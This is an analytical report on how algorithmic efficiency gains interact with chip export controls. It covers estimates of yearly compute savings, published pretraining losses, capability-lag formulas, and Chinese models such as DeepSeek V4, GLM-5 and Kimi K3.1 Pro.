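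Demand is also rising faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold. According to Chinese government figures cited by 冀, the country used about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists serving many users among the things Chinese companies find harder with less compute.

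As 冀 explains, copies of a model answer users independently, so inference needs fast links only within each copy, and an operator can spread the copies over many ordinary sites. The operator can also give less urgent work to slower chips. A restricted country can therefore use a mixed stock of chips much more easily for inference than for training, but every additional user still needs a share of those chips.

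## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

Training a frontier model and serving millions of users both take large numbers of chips, but the compute needed to reach any fixed result falls every year as researchers find better training methods, model designs and training text. The faster it falls, the less time a shortage of chips can keep a developer from a given capability.

### What the estimates measure

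The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. At a rate of three, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations today takes 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a leftward shift in the curve of capability plotted against training compute. With a better method, a developer can reach the old capability with less compute, or a higher one with the same compute.

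Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in several ways. Some fit a regression to many published models and attribute to better methods any improvement that compute does not explain. Others run ablations, in which they train models with and without a particular improvement and compare them. Price studies track what customers pay for a fixed level of performance, but the price also depends on hardware and competition.

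### Regression over published models

The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, with extra terms for progress over time. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, though the halving time could have been anywhere from about 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which later authors round to three. They also found that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

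The main difficulty is that newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a regression can't easily separate the two. In addition, most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 published scores and the formula

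score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of *C* as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They then related capability to training compute *F*:

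C = k × ln F + b

Here *k* measures the benefit of more compute and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues separated the two by comparing models within families that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so only compute could explain the differences within a family. The average *k* was 0.168 across Meta's first three Llama generations with enough data. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, a year.

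| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be four or five. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to nine. Their formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test.

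Benchmark scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so a rate based on them should be higher than one based on text prediction alone. But part of the difference between three and six may not be algorithmic efficiency, because in a regression that counts only training compute, gains from the extra inference of reasoning models show up as better algorithms.

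### Small experiments and gains that need scale

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained their own models instead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), they took one open training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations per model, six years of better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year.

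This figure leaves out what companies keep secret and everything after pretraining. It also comes from models about a million times smaller than frontier ones. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of new model designs was to make large runs possible, because training at scale becomes unstable and runs out of memory and bandwidth. Small experiments don't run into these problems, so they don't measure the benefit of solving them. They may overstate the benefit of better text, though, because a small model has little capacity and gains more from careful selection.

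Some gains appear to grow with scale. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*. According to the post, language models improved hugely when they switched in 2017–2018 from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which they still use, and the Transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow. The study also measured six smaller techniques by removing them one at a time. According to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, this list left out most of what the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 rely on, such as very fine-grained mixtures of experts, compressed attention and a newer optimiser. Adding up the six gains would therefore understate recent progress.

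Scale dependence matters for restricted developers because the same idea saves less compute in a smaller run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows smoothly in between, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.3. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have about a thirteenth of its effective compute. That is a modest extra handicap for a large Chinese company, but it would become serious if many innovations behaved this way. An actor with a hundred-thousandth of the leader's compute would miss nearly the whole gain.

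### Prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its 2025 study found that prices fell at different rates for different tasks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the slowest of those rates, ninefold a year.

These rates are higher than those for training compute because they combine several trends. A rough accounting, starting from the sixfold rate, goes as follows:

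- **Smaller models.** Under the Chinchilla law, a sixfold saving in training compute allows a model 2.4 times smaller with the same capability.
- **Cheaper hardware.** Gundlach and colleagues put this at 1.4 times a year.
- **Longer training of small models.** Ruiloba Portilla's finding that model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation falls by 42% a year adds a factor of about 1.7.

Together these multiply to 5.9 times a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.2 to explain. Better serving software, designs that use fewer weights per token, shorter answers and thinner profit margins could all contribute. The FrontierMath results of 2025 suggest that shorter answers alone can make a large difference.

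| Evidence | What stays fixed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 2024 | Text prediction | about 3 |
| Regression, 2025 | Capability on 38 benchmarks | about 6 (range 1–50) |
| Ablation at small scale, 2019–2025 | Scores on easy benchmarks | about 1.9 |
| Prices, 2025 | Benchmark score | 9 or more |
| Prices, 2026 | Benchmark score | about 13 |

For a restricted developer that wants to serve many users, the price trend is the closest guide, but hardware gains should be excluded because they depend on buying new chips. Dividing the 13-fold yearly price drop by the 1.4-fold hardware gain leaves about nine. If prices follow costs, the same chips could answer about nine times as many questions of fixed difficulty each year. Worldwide token use grows about tenfold a year, so this gain would not keep pace with demand.

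### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until late 2026, these estimates relied on public models and outsiders' guesses about closed ones. Then two leading companies released the pretraining losses of their own models. This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). At a loss of 0.90, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 41%, and at 0.76, 47%.

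OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's unpublished code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that developers should adopt this measure as a shared basis for safety standards. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

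OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so nobody outside the company can tell better methods from bigger runs. Raschka wishes for the same chart plotted against training operations. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests an explanation that requires no lasting speed-up, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused compute. The data fit this account. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports that the sample of unpublished code is small and that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

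Anthropic's figures are a useful check. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Since then, Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.225, which puts the fall since April at about 0.04 a year. But companies use unreleased models internally before customers see them, so adding them to a series of release dates exaggerates the speed-up. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the change within each series is meaningful.

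Capability progress also sped up, but the pattern suggests a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread running since 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, both companies got the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. If so, a restricted developer could expect a similar speed-up once it adopts the technique at scale, though reinforcement learning also needs compute.

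### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

The stronger evidence for algorithmic progress is a disclosure about training compute. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some far fewer, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning. One reply notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

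GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022. Training runs that grew fivefold a year from that point would have passed 10²⁶ within a year and reached about 10²⁸ by 2026. Anthropic thus advanced the frontier with at least some models that used less than five times GPT-4's compute. Kaplan's explanation, as 机器之心 summarises it, is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. (Several laws use that number to decide which models they cover, which is why Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵.)

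A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 37,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, or about 250,000 of the slower H20s if they could sustain the same percentage. A large Chinese company could plausibly assemble that many H20s, but it would still lack Anthropic's methods, which McCandlish believes are more efficient than those of Anthropic's competitors. The 10²⁶ figure also includes only the operations used to train the finished model. Kaplan stresses that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers use enormous amounts of it for experiments and synthetic data.

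Magic, a much smaller start-up, has reported similar gains. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (Magic, 2026) describes matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations, at a cost of about $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 systems. It also reports that a run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, produced a model that predicted text better than any open base model. Magic turned to algorithmic efficiency because it was short of chips. However, the comparison covers only text prediction, and a competitor that learned the same methods could apply them to far more chips.

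### From a yearly rate to a capability lag

A yearly rate translates directly into a delay. Suppose a leader first reaches some capability with *F* operations, and a restricted developer can afford only *F*/*R*. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, the capability takes *F*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The restricted developer reaches it when *g*ᵗ equals *R*, so

lag = ln R ÷ ln g

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a tenfold shortfall in compute means a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years, or 25 months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the lag is 15 months.

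| Yearly gain | 3-fold shortfall | 10-fold shortfall | 100-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 21 months | 43 months | 86 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 9 times | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |

Delay grows only with the logarithm of the compute shortfall, so controls are less effective than their size suggests. A second tenfold cut in a developer's compute adds only as much delay as the first. The uncertainty in *g* is also the largest here. Over Ho and colleagues' full range, a tenfold shortfall could mean a lag of seven months if the gain is 50-fold a year, or a permanent lag if there is no gain.

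The formula assumes that the restricted developer learns every new method at once. If it learns them a year late, the lag grows by a year. Published research spreads within weeks, but the leading companies keep much of their best work secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the 2026 speed-up comes from secret methods, *g* has risen for the leaders but not necessarily for anybody else.

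The formula also holds the restricted developer's chips constant. If its physical compute grows by a factor *h* each year, the lag becomes

lag = ln R ÷ ln (g × h)

For a developer whose compute doubles yearly, a tenfold compute shortfall means a delay of 15 months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 11 months if it grows sixfold. Export controls affect both the shortfall, *R*, and the growth of the developer's compute, *h*. A ban that stops a rival's compute stock from growing lengthens the delay for every later capability, because the leader's compute keeps growing, which raises *R*.

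Ho and colleagues' scale gives an independent check for the case where both sides' compute grows at the same rate. A tenfold shortfall in compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, about the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 at their high settings. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, so a developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods would trail by about eight months.

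### Access and ceiling

Better algorithms help both those who have chips and those who lack them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability as the compute it requires falls. The performance effect lets those who already have a lot of compute reach new capabilities.

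Ho and colleagues estimate that in one year the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold (the access effect), and that a developer training with the same compute as before gains about 0.3 units (the performance effect), more than half of the frontier's yearly progress. So a restricted developer may reach today's frontier within two years, but by then the leader may be more than one unit beyond it. The access effect therefore matters more where controls are meant to prevent a specific dangerous ability, and the performance effect matters more where they protect a military or commercial lead.

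### Does the lead shrink by itself?

Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, argue that the lead will shrink even if the leader's budget grows much faster than everyone else's. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8 times a year) and cheaper hardware (1.4 times), but only the frontier developer increases its spending, by 3.6 times a year. Loss follows a Chinchilla-type law:

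L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

*C* is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. If $1,000 initially buys 10²⁰ operations, the difference in loss between the two developers grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, by which time the frontier developer is spending a hundred billion times as much. The difference shrinks because both losses approach 1.7.

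The argument holds for loss. It supports a conclusion about escaping control over chip fabrication only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in capability, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Gundlach and colleagues support the step from loss to capability by fitting an S-shaped curve of scores on the MMLU exam against loss. The curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data scored higher. Scores on any test with a maximum eventually converge, because the leader cannot exceed the maximum while the others catch up. The Epoch scale was designed to avoid this. On it, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute scores 0.39 units lower, however large both runs are. The loss curves can come very close together while this gap stays the same if each halving of the removable loss adds the same amount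 of capability. Combining the constants of the two studies puts that amount at about 0.75 units, more than a year of frontier progress.

OpenAI's numbers fit this picture loosely. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The difference of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the later model is smaller than the peak gap in Gundlach and colleagues' model, although their law describes different text.

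Models with equal losses can also differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 133 and 141.

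Vladimir Ivanov measured the same effect in models with downloadable weights (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). Reasoning models whose base models had the same loss gained capability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did, with a range of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress among these models therefore happened outside pretraining, where Gundlach and colleagues' law does not apply. This could help a restricted developer, because reinforcement learning on a modest base model may take less compute than a larger pretraining run. It could equally help the leader, who can do more reinforcement learning.

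Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach skills that human text does not contain. They also exempt adversarial settings, where an agent wins by finding situations its opponent handles badly, so a small advantage can decide most contests. These settings include cyberattack and defence, which are among the uses that export controls target.

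Data on whether cheaper or smaller models catch up with the best ones are mixed. Among commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on a harder version of MMLU shrank quickly. Among models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, though the evidence was thin. This difference makes sense because a user with a fixed budget can rent a model someone else trained, and can run larger ones as prices fall. Catching up is therefore much more plausible for people who use models than for those who have to train them. A restricted country gets that benefit only if another developer sells it access or publishes the weights.

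### Whether finding better algorithms takes chips

If algorithmic research needs large clusters, controls on chips also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested that premise in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had adopted. For each, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

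The innovations often needed very little computation by current standards. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight GPUs. Eight H100s running at 35% of peak speed would do this in about four hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the same attention step, used about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take the same machine two and a half days. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because their results are mathematically identical to those of the methods they replace and need no full training run to confirm. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training across machines, used hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s.

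Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have blocked. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap at the total operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have blocked only about half. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware.

The count has gaps that mostly favour this conclusion. Papers describe the experiments that worked, so the count omits failed attempts. It also omits secret innovations, everything after pretraining, and the larger follow-up runs in which other teams confirmed that an innovation still helps at scale. However, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for ideas that suit small clusters. Blocking half the known innovations might also cut progress by more than half, since the blocked half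 might contain most of the gains. Barnett proposes measuring the value of each innovation as future work.

The compute needed for algorithmic innovations is also rising. Among those that needed a meaningful amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, or about a month's work for that cluster. That would exclude most universities and small groups but not a large Chinese laboratory.

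The remaining constraint on such a laboratory is the number of experiments it can run. With a tenth of the chips, it can run about a tenth as many experiments of a given size, and it has to divide its chips between experiments, training its next model and serving customers. Ideas whose benefits appear only in large runs need the most chips to test, so a shortage probably affects them most. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have made many past improvements in training text simply by trying out variants. McCandlish also expects AI to do more algorithmic research and to speed it up. Automated researchers are models that run on chips, so a developer with more chips could run more of them.

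## Models built with restricted access to chips

Since October 2022, Chinese developers have had to build models with restricted access to leading-edge chips. Their results are an imperfect natural experiment. Chinese companies kept the Nvidia chips they already had and went on buying the versions that Nvidia designed for China. They also rented chips in foreign data centres, lawfully until at least November 2026, and could train on the answers of American models. A strong Chinese model therefore doesn't prove that anyone managed without leading-edge fabrication. There is also no control group, because nobody knows what the same companies would have built with free access to chips.

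A model that runs on Chinese chips may have been trained on others. Developers disclose much more about running models on Chinese chips than about training on them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. According to the V3 technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on all 2,048 chips.

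At six operations per active weight per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips therefore averaged 35% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a normal figure for training on unrestricted chips. DeepSeek avoided most of the cost of the slow links by changing both the model and the software:

- Each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights, which cuts the arithmetic.
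- Most of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and half the traffic of 16-bit ones.
- The software sends each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers are the slowest.
- Transfers run while the chips compute, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage them.

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. The 2025 *Nature* version of the R1 paper reports that this stage used 512 H800s and cost about $294,000. The better-known figure of $5.6 million is for V3. It assumes a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour and excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

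TSMC made Nvidia's H800 on the same process as the H100, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are evidence that a developer can manage with fewer leading-edge chips, but not that it can manage without them.

### GLM-5 and the claim of domestic training

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, has been on the American trade blacklist since January 2025, so it cannot legally buy controlled chips. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the company's February 2026 model of the same name, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as V3.

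Press reports have described GLM-5 as trained entirely on Huawei chips. If true, this would be the best evidence so far that a developer can build a strong model without TSMC. But the claim is unconfirmed, and it is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that GLM-5 runs on Chinese chips. A company can adapt a finished model to another chip in weeks, whereas pretraining needs thousands of chips to work together for months.

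The claim of "only domestic chips" is certainly wrong if it refers to serving the model. In its acknowledgements, Zhipu thanks 21 companies that serve it, including Amazon, Google and the American chipmaker Cerebras.

### DeepSeek V4 and V4.1 Flash

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by DeepSeek's research team, describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion. Those figures imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash. At V3's average speed per chip, 10,000 H800s could do the Pro run in about a month.

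DeepSeek designed V4 mainly to process long texts with less computation and memory. The model compresses its stored context in two ways. One method merges neighbouring entries and uses only the most relevant results, while the other merges far more entries together and uses all the results. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much stored context. Stored context limits output on long texts, so this tenfold cut lets older, memory-bound chips serve many more users.

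The DeepSeek team also calculated how much link speed this kind of model needs. In V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert requires 6,144 operations per byte of traffic, so each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at about 920 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, would need only about 150 gigabytes per second for this work, and Huawei lists more than five times that. Faster links would bring little benefit here, so controls on link speed would not constrain this work.

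DeepSeek tested this software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, where it ran inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong earlier versions. However, the team checked its training programs bit by bit against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and designed them around the layout of Nvidia's processors. This makes it much more likely that V4 was pretrained on Nvidia chips than on Ascend chips, though it doesn't prove it.

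Later stages of training have moved further onto domestic chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 family on an Ascend SuperPOD with all weights trainable. Post-training improves a finished base model, usually with far less compute than pretraining, so this is progress towards domestic training, but a smaller step than pretraining on Ascend chips would be.

There is now strong evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can serve models in production. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on them, and TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as the code DeepSeek uses in production. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from live traffic on the Ascend 950DT. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens, half of all users received their first token within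 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at 138 tokens per second.

In that report, each chip processes 929,600 input tokens per second if text the system has already stored is included, but only 26,030 of new text. The larger number is the smaller one divided by 2.8%, the share of input that was new. It mostly reflects how often users resend the same long documents, and any chip would get the same boost.

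Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. They argue that the companies need each other because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading laboratory of its own to prove its chips. They consider Huawei's software already mature, although DeepSeek reportedly failed to train on Ascend chips in 2025.

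### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest model whose weights anyone could download. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model, with particular gains in coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

Moonshot did no new pretraining for K3.1 Pro. The company kept K3's size and put much more compute into post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once, according to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (虎嗅, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site whose title says that Kimi wants everything but has limited chips. The model's score on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from about 44 to 55. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*,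 reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index.

A developer with restricted access to chips thus raised its score by a quarter in about three months without a new large training run. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts at problems, which is well suited to memory-rich chips and can be spread across many sites. Moonshot may have used memory-rich chips, but it has disclosed less about K3's hardware than DeepSeek did about V3's. In a public question session in 2025, Moonshot's team wrote that it trained on H800s and had fewer chips than its American rivals.

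In November 2026 Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, quickly adapted K3.1 Pro for training on its S5000 card. 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程完成Kimi K3.1 Pro训练适配* (2026) lists the steps that now work, including loading the model, dividing it among chips and synchronising gradients. A customer could therefore fine-tune the model on S5000 cards, but this is not evidence that Moonshot built it on them.

### Similar scores from less compute

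Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (China) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
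| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

R1, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about a ninetieth of the compute, if the guess for Grok 4's compute is right. At equal compute, Chinese developers did at least as well as American ones, since DeepSeek-V3.2, released four months after OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored almost six points higher with less compute.

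Between the end of 2024 and early 2026, the leading Chinese training runs with firm estimates used between 3 and 7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's largest run grew about threefold from V3 to V4-Pro in 16 months, or 2.2-fold a year, while frontier runs had recently been growing about fivefold a year. A chip shortage would produce this pattern, but so could a deliberate preference for cheap models. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests that small runs are no longer limited to developers with restricted access to chips.

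### How far behind

Some estimates of the gap compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI compares the best models of the two countries on its index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index and counts the days between each open-weight release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies a similar method to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it on a common scale with earlier models.

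| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 64 days |
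| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models | 177 days |

The two figures for K3.1 Pro are the smallest, and they are probably too small. Raschka's gap for K3.1 Pro grew from 64 to 93 days in a month only because Moonshot released nothing new, so a gap measured on release day is the minimum for that model. He also notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

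Matching dates also makes the gap look shorter. The record for closed models rises in steps, so an open model that scores slightly above an old record gets the date of the next, much better release. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, its 8-point gap amounts to nearly seven months, but matching dates gives four. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

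The gap seems to have narrowed. In Raschka's data, R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months is also well above every recent estimate.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on the day its weights came out, almost three times as far as K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon can buy any chip it likes. Part of any laboratory's lag must therefore come from things other than chip access, such as skill, budget or a late start.

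### Which benchmarks

DeepSeek V4's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, CAISI judged it about as capable as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek estimated its lag in reasoning at three to six months.

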